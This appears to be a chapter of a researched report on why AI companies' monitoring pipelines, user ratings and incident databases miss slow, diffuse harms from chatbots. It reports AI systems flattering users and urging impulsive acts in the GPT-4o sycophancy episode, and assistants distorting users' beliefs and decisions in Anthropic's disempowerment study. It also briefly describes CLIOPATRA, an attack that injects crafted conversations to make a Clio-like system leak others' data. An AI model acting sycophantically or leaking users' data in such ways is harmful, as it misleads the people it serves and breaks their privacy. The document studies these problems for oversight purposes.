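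The 33 conversations about paint might instead join a cluster of 3,300 about home decorating. That cluster easily passes the size check, but the paint conversations make up only 1% of it. The model that writes the description reads 50 randomly chosen answers from the cluster, and the chance that none of the 33 is among them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Even if one is included, it will probably make no difference, because the model is instructed to choose a title that reflects most of the answers.

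Asking a different question at the extraction step would solve this. If analysts had Claude check each conversation for repeated requests to approve a decision, all 1,980 would be grouped together, but someone would first have to think of asking that question.

### Lists of known harms

Companies also use automated classifiers, which sort conversations into categories fixed in advance. For some of its safety work, Clio has a model rate how concerning each conversation is from 1 to 5. The instructions give an example for each score, such as a friendly chat about favourite books for 1, possible self-harm for 4, and an explicit threat of violence for 5. A conversation in which a user asks for the fourth time whether sage green is all right for the hallway would correctly score 1 on this scale. All 1,980 conversations in the example could score 1, because the model rates each one separately.

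Human reviewers mostly ranked conversations in the same order as the model, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect agreement). Tamkin and colleagues then treated the model's scores as the correct answer when they checked Anthropic's other safety classifiers. This worked well for recognised harms, showing for example that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. But a harm that nobody had thought of when writing the scale would probably get a low score from the model, the reviewers and the classifiers. For readability, the published chart comparing the scores with the classifiers also leaves out clusters with an average score below 1.75. A slow, diffuse harm would probably fall in those clusters.

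Sorting conversations into a list written for another purpose can hide new behaviour too. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) used Clio to match conversations to the closest entry in O*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks. If someone could no longer plan a day without asking the assistant, Clio would probably match their conversations to an ordinary scheduling task, leaving nothing unclassified to prompt a second look.

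Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied several filters in a Google study, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, of 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini. They removed conversations that fitted none of their five categories or were too vague to classify. In the recreation category, they kept only clusters that matched trends they had already found in the press, on social media or in blog posts. They also dropped every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations. Together, these filters left 831 clusters.

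The filters make sense for comparing clear examples of each use, which was the team's aim. But they would have removed a new recreational use that no journalist or blogger had noticed. Tucker-Ray and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some uses entirely, partly because their software analysed only the text of requests, not the images.

### Trimming the heaviest users

Before a company changes a product, it often gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with a group that has the old one. A few very heavy users can distort the averages, and some of the apparent heavy use comes from bots or faulty timers. Analysts therefore often remove extreme values or cap them, counting anything above a limit as the limit.

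Suppose 1% of users spend three hours a day with the old version of a chatbot and nine hours a day with the new one, while everyone else's use stays the same, at under two hours. Average daily use rises by 3.6 minutes (1% of 360 minutes). If analysts cap daily use at two hours, three hours and nine hours both count as two, and the measured effect is zero. Counting the people who reach the cap would not help, because they make up 1% of users with either version. The analysts would need to look at the uncapped times of those people.

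Privacy methods can also discard signs of a new harm. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes software that measures how much each user writes about each of a fixed set of subjects. If a user's total exceeds a limit *B*, the software multiplies all of that user's figures by *B* ÷ total. With a limit of 20, someone with 300 conversations about loneliness and 100 about recipes would count as 15 and 5, the same as someone who actually had 15 and 5. The limit keeps any one person from having much influence on the published result, but it also hides how much the heaviest users use the system, and a harm that builds up with use might appear in them first.

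### The bots that hid a fall in Wikipedia's readers

A filter can also hide a change by letting too much through. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, tries to separate visits by people from visits by bots. In May and June 2025, it recorded unusually high traffic that appeared to be human. That October, the foundation's Marshall Miller wrote in a blog post that much of this traffic had come from bots. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, a surge of visits from Brazil first pointed to the problem. The bots' makers had designed them to evade Wikipedia's detection, as heise online's *Wikipedia* also reports.

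The foundation improved its detection rules and reclassified the traffic. Human page views had seemed to be holding steady, but the new figures showed that they had fallen by about 8% in a year. For example, if people made 100 million visits last year and 92 million this year, but the software counted 8 million of this year's bot visits as human, the total would still be 100 million and nobody would see a reason to check it. The surge from Brazil drew attention because it was too big to pass for normal. If the bots had increased just fast enough to replace the missing readers, the fall might have stayed hidden for longer.

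The true fall may be smaller than 8%. The chart that Computing reproduces has revised figures only from April 2025 onwards, so if similar bots were already evading detection in 2024, the earlier figures are too high.

The cause of the fall is also disputed. *Wikipedia says traffic is falling due to AI search summaries* (Ha, 2025) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation blamed search engines that answer questions with AI, along with social video. Google has disputed claims that its AI summaries reduce traffic to websites. Better bot detection revealed the fall in traffic, but it cannot settle what caused it.

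### Why filter at all?

Wikipedia still has to filter bots out of its page-view counts to measure how much people read it. Bots make up 35% of its page views, according to slides by Wikimedia. They also account for 65% of its most expensive traffic, because they request obscure pages that the servers do not keep ready.

Privacy is the strongest reason to filter conversation data, and Clio's minimum cluster size may not be strict enough to protect it. Razeghi describes an attack called CLIOPATRA, in which an attacker adds specially written conversations to the data to make a system like Clio reveal sensitive information from someone else's conversations. Lowering the minimum cluster size to catch more new patterns would expose more people.

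Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The software adds random noise to its results so that, for any possible result:

chance of the result with your conversation ≤ e^ε × chance of it without your conversation + δ

The same must hold if "with" and "without" are swapped. A smaller ε means stricter privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used an ε of at most 0.04 and a δ of zero. Since e^0.04 is about 1.04, including or leaving out one conversation could change the chance of any result by at most about 4%.

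This protection makes the pipeline miss some topics. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) added differential privacy to a system modelled on Clio. Their software finds clusters with a noisy method, adds noise to each cluster's size and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a limit. They ran it on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a version without privacy protection it also found.

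| Privacy setting | ε for the clustering step | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300 between the very low and high settings. Even the step from very low to low, which cut the number of summaries by only 11%, cut the share of topics recovered by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that their method may systematically leave out certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which.

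An analyst who read only the surviving summaries would not notice the loss. A language model that compared summaries from the two versions chose the private ones 62% to 70% of the time, including at the strictest setting. Both kinds scored poorly, though, averaging below 1.4 on a separate scale of 1 to 5. Quality checks on the output can therefore look fine while most of the topics are missing.

Asking more questions of the same data makes the problem worse. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, let a model propose categories freely, add noise to the number of records in each and keep a category only if the noisy count exceeds

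τ = 1 + σz

Here σ is the amount of noise, and z is chosen so that a category containing a single record passes the threshold with probability δ. If σ is 10 and δ is one in a million, z is about 4.75 and the threshold is about 49 records. If the analyst wants four attributes, such as topic and mood, each at three levels of detail, the privacy allowance has to cover 12 steps, so σ rises to about 35 and the threshold to about 182 records.

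Chen and colleagues try to recover some of what falls below the threshold. Another model uses the surviving categories and its general knowledge to suggest missing ones, and the software then sorts the rejected records again. This should help with rare but familiar subjects, but it will help less with a harm that nobody has described, because the model is unlikely to suggest it. The software also never divides the records under "other" further, although they may be the best place to look for something new.

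### Checking what the filters remove

A company can keep its filters and still check what they remove. To do that, it has to keep the original records, at least for a while, as NASA did with its flagged readings. Conversations are more sensitive, and privacy law or the company's own promises may require it to delete them. As a compromise, it could keep a small random sample from users who have agreed to this, and let only a few staff read it. Those users may differ from the ones who don't agree, but researchers would still have some original conversations to go back to. Clio's summaries are safer to keep, but they don't help if they omit the important detail.

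The company should also publish its rejection rate, with a separate figure for each reason the pipeline discards records. According to a listing of Anthropic's usage data on the website Baselight, the label "not_classified" covers both data that Anthropic filtered for privacy and data that it could not classify. If the share of data with this label rose, a reader could not tell whether more groups had fallen below the size limit or people had begun doing something that fitted no category.

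Publishing the rate would reduce privacy very little. With an ε of 0.04, a standard method would change a count by about 25 records on average, which hardly matters if the pipeline rejects 60,000. Publishing it could help people trying to evade detection, as Wikipedia's bots did, so a company might delay the figures or keep the exact limits secret, as Anthropic does with *k*.

An alarm on the rejection rate would catch some new patterns and miss others. Suppose the pipeline in the earlier example normally rejects 60,000 of a million conversations, or 6.0%. The 1,980 new rejections raise this to 6.2%. If the rate normally moves by 0.2 points from month to month, nobody will notice. But if all 1,980 are in one language that supplies 50,000 conversations, the rate for that language jumps from 6% to about 10%. Calculating the rate separately for each language, region and broad subject is therefore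 worthwhile. The alarm would still miss a harm that affects every group equally. It would also miss one that grows slowly if the software compares each month only with the month before, so the software should also compare the rate with a fixed earlier period.

Frequent measurements make such alarms practical. One of Anthropic's earlier reports used conversations from a single week in November 2025, according to Anthropic's *Data Documentation*. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes a newer system that samples conversations every day. An alarm on that system's daily rejection rate would be a small addition.

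For a harm that is spread evenly, it may work better to have someone read a random sample of the conversations the pipeline rejects. In the example, the pipeline now rejects 61,980 conversations, and 3.2% of them show the new pattern. A random 200 of these would include about six that show it, while a random 200 from the whole million would probably include none. Someone who read six people repeatedly asking for approval, on six different subjects, might well see the connection. Reading 200 conversations is manageable, since Anthropic's staff read that many to check Clio's summaries, half chosen at random and half from those flagged by safety software. The reviewers would need the same restricted access as Anthropic's safety staff. At Google, Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not do this check because their privacy rules kept people from reading individual conversations.

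Once somebody has recognised a pattern, the company should look for it in older data. Razeghi points out that clusters from different runs need not match, so a cluster that doubles in size between March and June may simply have different boundaries. Applying the same fixed definition to both months avoids this. Analysts can use open-ended clustering to discover a pattern, then add it to a fixed list to follow it over time.

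Rerunning Clio costs little. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for extraction. Asking a new question about old conversations means paying for extraction again, but trying a different minimum cluster size on the stored summaries would cost at most $3.81.

Changes to the pipeline can also look like changes in behaviour. Older Wikimedia counts mixed people with bots that openly identified themselves, according to slides on Carnegie Mellon University's website. That leaves roughly ten years of one measurement and five of another, which can't simply be joined into one series. AI companies will face this problem more often because they replace their models quickly. Tamkin and colleagues plan to keep updating Clio to the newest Claude models, and a new model may summarise the same conversation differently. The company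 should run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a while, as Shanklin did with his two ozone instruments at Halley.

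## What can AI companies see in their usage logs and user ratings?

Even if a company's filters discarded nothing, its usage logs would cover only what happens in the chat window. For millions of people, they record the exact words on both sides, the time of each message and the account it came from, without relying on anyone's memory. A company can count how many people asked about divorce on a given day, or how often one account came back in a month.

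Usage logs reveal little about what happens after a user closes the app. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes people who have Claude write their romantic messages, down to the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. The log contains every draft, but it usually can't show whether the user sent the message, what came of it, or whether he could still write one by himself. The recipient may never have used a chatbot, so no company's logs record how the messages affect her. If the user moves half his questions to a rival's app, or to an open-weight model on his own laptop, his use appears to halve, and an analyst might conclude that he needs less help.

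### 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors worked outside it. They wanted to know how often a conversation might leave someone less in charge of their own life. By their definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely reveals what somebody's values are, so the team measured the *potential* for each of these:

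- *Reality distortion potential*: the assistant may lead the user into false beliefs. In a severe case, it confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- *Value judgment distortion potential*: the user leaves moral judgments to the assistant. In a severe case, the user does so systematically and trusts nobody else's ethical guidance.
- *Action distortion potential*: the user leaves decisions or actions that involve their values to the assistant. In a severe case, this happens across many parts of life.

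Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor knows more and controls the prescriptions, so could harm the patient, but most doctors don't abuse that power. Similarly, someone who asks Claude for a letter to an estranged father and sends it unchanged may have got the letter they wanted.

The team used Clio to study 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user meant harm. It kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept. A larger Claude model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, a lenient test on a four-level scale.

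Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 had signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

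Including moderate cases, the rate was about 8% in conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% on health, and below 1% on software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many programmers use Claude. It would fall if more of them signed up, even if Claude's advice on relationships didn't improve.

The team also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting sending a message that Claude had drafted ("it wasn't me") or acting on a false belief. It found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, actual action distortion in 0.018%, and no actual value judgment distortion. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice often don't come back to report it, and people who still believe something false have no regret to report.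 That seems right, though the model that rated the conversations must also have counted some false positives.

For slow harms, the main weakness is again that the model rates each conversation separately. The team's scale rates a question like "should I send this now?" as mild, and the headline rates include only moderate cases and above. A woman who consulted Claude before every small decision, 300 times a year, could therefore be missing from those rates. The definition also leaves out the loss of a skill, unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so Claude's users could get steadily worse at arithmetic without changing any of these figures.

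### Why did the rate rise during 2025?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the team could not rate a normal week from a year earlier. Instead, it sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, month by month, from late 2024 to late 2025. The company keeps these rated conversations for longer.

The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual disempowerment increased in the summer and then fell again at the end. Sharma and colleagues go through several explanations and do not settle on one:

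- People may have brought riskier subjects to Claude. They did, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so this cannot be the whole explanation.
- The models may have changed. The timing roughly fits the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took several months, and a new model alone should have produced a sudden step.
- Users may have become more vulnerable, or more willing to talk about it. The team doubts the former, because there is no obvious reason for a whole population's troubles to follow a clear trend.
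- Different people may have been giving ratings, or the same people may have been rating different things.

The last possibility is easy to underestimate. In an invented example, users rate 1,000 conversations about relationships in a month. In 400 of them the user is complaining that Claude lost track of the conversation, and another 50, or 5% of the total, have disempowerment potential. Then a better model comes out, and the complaints drop to 150. There are now 750 rated conversations, and still 50 with disempowerment potential, which is 6.7%. The rate has risen by a third because Claude's improvement reduced the total number of rated conversations.

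Anthropic could test some of the possible explanations for the rise. Giving the same opening messages to each version of Claude would show how much the models had changed. Following only users who gave ratings throughout the year would remove the effect of new people joining. These tests would narrow down the explanations, though neither would account for the whole rise.

### Do users dislike these conversations?

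User ratings mostly don't reveal these harms. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs that users' value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, and in many of those conversations the user had already expressed regret. A thumbs-down was therefore somewhat useful as a warning, but only after the user had noticed the harm.

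The comparison is limited because people rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may simply like to defer to someone else.

The ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train their models. Often they first train a *preference model*, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. The team tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, and the team selected the reply that the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of selected replies that were disempowering. That is better than the raw thumbs ratings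 would suggest, but it means that this part of training did little to discourage such replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of what happened when an update gave user ratings more influence over GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model.

In the relevant stage of training, the model writes replies, software scores them with several *reward signals*, and the model becomes more likely to write replies that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked good alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

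OpenAI ran its usual checks before the release. The results generally looked good, both in tests on prepared questions and in A/B tests, which compared the ratings and usage of a small group on the new version with everyone else's. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance, but none of the checks that a new version had to pass tested for sycophancy.

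OpenAI released the new version because its figures were good, although a few people were uneasy about it. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first statement.

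The A/B test misled OpenAI much as the South Pole station misled NASA in 1984. Each was a trusted check that wrongly contradicted an odd observation. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release even when the A/B results look good.

OpenAI caught this problem within days because the change was large and sudden, so users could compare ChatGPT with how it had behaved a few days earlier. But the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each had made the model slightly more agreeable, each might have passed its A/B test with a slightly better score than the last, and there would have been no sudden change for users to notice.

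### How ratings can improve while a harm grows

Users rate a response within seconds or minutes, so their ratings can miss harms that appear months later. Consider an assistant that comments on job applications, again with invented figures. A candid version points out weak paragraphs, and 70% of its ratings are positive. An agreeable version mostly praises, and 80% of its ratings are positive. Over the next half year, one application in ten leads to an interview for people who used the candid version, compared with one in eleven for people who used the agreeable one. The company sees positive ratings rise by ten percentage points, while applicants are unlikely to notice a few extra rejections because most applications are rejected anyway.

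Ratings can also rise because unhappy people leave. If 900 users give a thumbs-up 80% of the time, and 100 who feel badly advised do so 30% of the time, the average is 75%, assuming everyone rates equally often. When those 100 stop using the product, the average rises to 80%, even though nobody who stayed is better off.

A harm can change how people judge the assistant. Someone who has stopped writing her own letters has less to compare the assistant's with, and more reason to be grateful for them. She will also use the product more, which most companies count as success. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with the job applications, where users are eventually disappointed, but less with the letter-writer, who may be satisfied for years.

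### Joining logs to people's wellbeing

To find out how users are doing, a company has to ask them. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, did this in two ways in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They focused on ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to the model aloud.

For the first part, software checked more than 3 million real conversations for 25 signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. No person read them. The team compared ordinary voice users with "power users", who had been among the voice feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. It also invited both groups to take a short survey and received 4,076 replies.

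Even among power users, most of the emotional signs appeared in less than 1% of the typical user's conversations. They came up regularly among the top tenth, and in more than half of conversations for a handful of people. The team followed about 6,000 power users for up to three months. Among those with at least 14 days of use, the signs mostly stayed level or became less frequent, but they became more frequent in a small group. The team could not tell from the logs whether ChatGPT had caused the increase or whether something had happened in those people's lives.

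The survey received 4,076 replies, but the team could link only about 400 respondents to the conversations it analyzed. The classifiers worked only in English, so the team kept only people who had more than 80% of their conversations in English. The survey invitation appeared on ChatGPT's website, while the voice feature had at first been available only on phones. Still, people who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend showed more emotional signs in their conversations, which is some evidence that the classifiers detected something real.

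The second part was a randomised trial. The team recruited 2,539 people, and the 981 who completed the trial used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

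By the end of the study, participants were on average a little less lonely but socialised less. People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialised less, and reported more dependence and more problematic use. The correlation between time spent on ChatGPT and the change in socialising was −0.217, which squares to about 0.05, so differences in use go along with about 5% of the variation in that change between people.

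This does not prove that heavy use does harm, because the trial randomly assigned only the voice and the topic. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the five minutes, and those who socialised less at the start went on to use it slightly more. More use still predicted less socialising after the team adjusted for how much people socialised at the start, but an argument with a friend in the second week, for example, could have caused both the heavier use and the drop in socialising. OpenAI describes these correlations as "not causal" in its own summary of the work. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT contributed to the overall drop in loneliness.

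The trial did assign people to voice or text at random, and Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice makes people emotional. Someone with only the logs might have concluded that it does, because in an early sample of nearly 400,000 real conversations, most emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. Phang and colleagues think that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. For the same amount of use, the voice groups reported less loneliness and less dependence than the text group, though this advantage shrank with longer use.

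Phang and colleagues also caution that four weeks may be too short for wellbeing to change, that the study relied on self-reports, and that people told what to talk about may not behave naturally. They add that averages over the whole platform may hide effects on a small group.

The newer *Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period. It surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing "through lower human interaction", in the words of the paper's full title. That fits the pattern among OpenAI's heavy users, though here too people chose how much to chat. Because it used surveys, the study could include 108 people who had stopped using chatbots by the second survey, whose wellbeing a company's logs could not have shown. However,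 63% of the original group did not return, and the statistical correction for this depends on assumptions about people who could not be reached.

### How many users show signs of distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The last column applies these estimates to 800 million weekly users, the figure that Sharma and colleagues give for that autumn.

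| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The suicide figures for messages include implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, which the figures for users leave out.

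OpenAI points out that small detector errors matter when something is this rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose 500 out of a million users have signs of psychosis or mania. The detector finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, or about 300 people. The company would report 700 users, or 0.07%, and more than two in five of them would be mistakes. If engineers then cut the false flag rate to 0.02%, the reported rate would drop to 0.06% even if no one's mental health had changed. OpenAI warns that its later figures may not be comparable with the ones it has already published because its methods will change.

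The figures also don't show how ChatGPT affects people. Many people have suicidal thoughts in any week, and some of them would tell a chatbot. Without knowing how common such thoughts are among similar people who don't use a chatbot, we can't tell whether 0.15% means that ChatGPT harms its users, helps them, or has no effect. A rising rate would be almost as ambiguous, since it could mean that more people are willing to tell ChatGPT about these thoughts.

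OpenAI also reported that a new model gave responses that fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less often in real conversations. OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, which would leave very different numbers of people with a bad answer.

### What companies choose to publish

On 7 October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers. Teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and under 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A Chinese report based on Reuters, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), adds that nearly half of teenagers who got a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI offered this as a sign that its measures work.

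The reminder figure has no comparison group. Many chats end within any given five minutes, and the company would need data from users without reminders to know how many. The average has the weakness that Phang and colleagues described a year and a half earlier in OpenAI's own research, because it hides the small group at the top that needs watching. None of these numbers measures how the teenagers are doing.

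On the same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk". The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. Its testers discussed suicide, self-harm and disordered eating from more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents' accounts, and the parents' accounts got no alerts. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that linking can take hours to take effect and that most of the tests had probably ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. The two publications can both be accurate because they measure different things, minutes in OpenAI's and parental alerts in the institute's. A parent who read only OpenAI's would not learn that the alerts were in dispute.

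Still, only the AI companies could have done most of the research in this field. Only Anthropic could rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week, and only OpenAI could withdraw a model three days after completing its release. The companies can also read individual messages. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents about people reading real ChatGPT prompts, some of them sensitive, to help improve OpenAI's models. But the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. That group also looks for dark conversations, which a slow harm might never produce.

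Companies have mixed incentives to look for harms and correct them. A more agreeable model gets better ratings and probably more use, so making it less agreeable would lower its ratings and probably its use. Measuring a harm also creates a record that others can demand in court. The Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several American states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety in June 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Such pressure could lead a company to look harder for harms or to keep fewer records of them.

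AI companies have so far published some findings that reflect badly on them. Anthropic's researchers reported a rise in disempowerment potential that they could not explain, and OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its own testers. Both teams released the instructions for their classifiers, so another company could run the same checks on its own logs. But the companies chose the questions, definitions and dates, and outsiders cannot tell what else they measured but did not publish. A company could remove some of that doubt with little effort by announcing in advance which figures it will publish, how it will calculate them and on what day, and then keeping to that plan even when the figures are bad.

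## Why do incident reports miss harms spread thinly over many people?

A slow, diffuse harm may never produce an event to report. An incident report records one identifiable event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, such as a crash, a wrongful arrest or a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. Most public knowledge of AI harm comes from these reports, and the public collections of them don't depend on what a company chooses to release.

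### How a case gets into a database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers to send in links, mostly to news articles, and on human editors to decide what counts as an incident. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it had received 5,866 submissions by the spring of 2026, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors pass on cases they happen to read about rather than searching for them.

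The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and everything else. The software handles four days of news at a time, so if a family sues a year after a death, the lawsuit may enter as a second incident. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports over 17,000 entries in the monitor and over 1,600 in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Duplicates account for some of the difference.

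A harm must pass six filters, listed by Mengesha and colleagues, to appear in either collection. It must be detectable, somebody must recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. The chances of passing each filter multiply. To use invented figures, a fatal driverless car crash with a 95% chance at each filter would have a 74% chance of getting in, while a harm with a 10% chance at each would have one chance in a million.

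News coverage makes the difference larger. Journalists need an event, preferably a recent one, and someone affected by it who is willing to talk. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to favour sudden, dramatic harm to individual English speakers with the means to make themselves heard. They contrast this with a hypothetical credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant can afford to fight it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

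Some definitions of an incident exclude slow harms. The AIAAIC Repository, a third collection, defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. That leaves out a skill that fades over five years, which is neither sudden nor public. The OECD's definition is wider because it includes a "series of events", but the OECD's monitor still draws its cases from the news.

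The AIID's editors know about the gap. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025), they raised the question that Rao and colleagues discuss, about harm that may be unobservable in any one person. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* still lists as unsolved the problem of how to count the harm when one model affects many people slightly.

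A few entries do describe patterns. One in the AIID is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. But such an entry can only appear after somebody has measured the pattern and published a figure, so the database did not detect it.

### One case in 51

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and that 1 million of them would develop chronic insomnia in any given year anyway. If the chatbot raises the risk by 2%:

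1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000 extra cases a year

There are now 1,020,000 cases, and the chatbot caused one in 51 of them. As with the sleeping-pill prescriptions, nothing distinguishes the extra cases from the rest. A woman who lies awake after long evening chats may blame the chatbot, her night shifts or her new baby, and a doctor with her complete medical history could not identify the cause much more reliably.

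Suppose one sufferer in 10,000 publicly blames the chatbot and gets into a newspaper. Before the harm there would be 100 such stories a year, and afterwards 102. If a television documentary then made people twice as willing to come forward, there would be 204. If press interest fell by a tenth instead, there would be 92, and the problem would seem to be shrinking.

Careful editing would not help, because on average only two of the 102 stories would be about people the chatbot had really kept awake. An editor who insisted on good evidence in each case would reject all 102, which would be correct for all but those two.

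### Heart attacks among people who took Vioxx

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and similar events. Many people who took it were older and had arthritis, and some would have had heart attacks anyway. A doctor whose 68-year-old patient had one could blame age, smoking or blood pressure, and had little reason to report the painkiller. The reports that did reach the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not show how many heart attacks had gone unreported, or how many would have happened without the drug.

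Harms are much easier to spot when the outcome is otherwise rare. In 1998 the maker of another painkiller, bromfenac, withdrew it within a year of launch, after about a dozen patients with liver failure had died or needed a transplant. Sudden liver failure is so unusual that these few cases were enough to raise suspicion of the drug.

The first strong evidence of harm from rofecoxib came from VIGOR, a trial that Bombardier and colleagues published in 2000. About 4,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took rofecoxib and about 4,000 took naproxen, an older painkiller. Twenty people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen, though the published paper counted only 17 of the 20. Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts. Naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain the whole gap, far more than aspirin does, but the trial had no placebo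 group to rule this out.

A later trial, APPROVe, did have a placebo group. Merck gave 2,586 people either rofecoxib or a placebo to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Bresalier and colleagues reported in 2005 that 46 people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, a stroke or another event caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 on placebo, or 1.50 events per 100 people per year against 0.78. So the drug caused about half of the events in the rofecoxib group, but nobody could tell which events those were. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004 because of these results.

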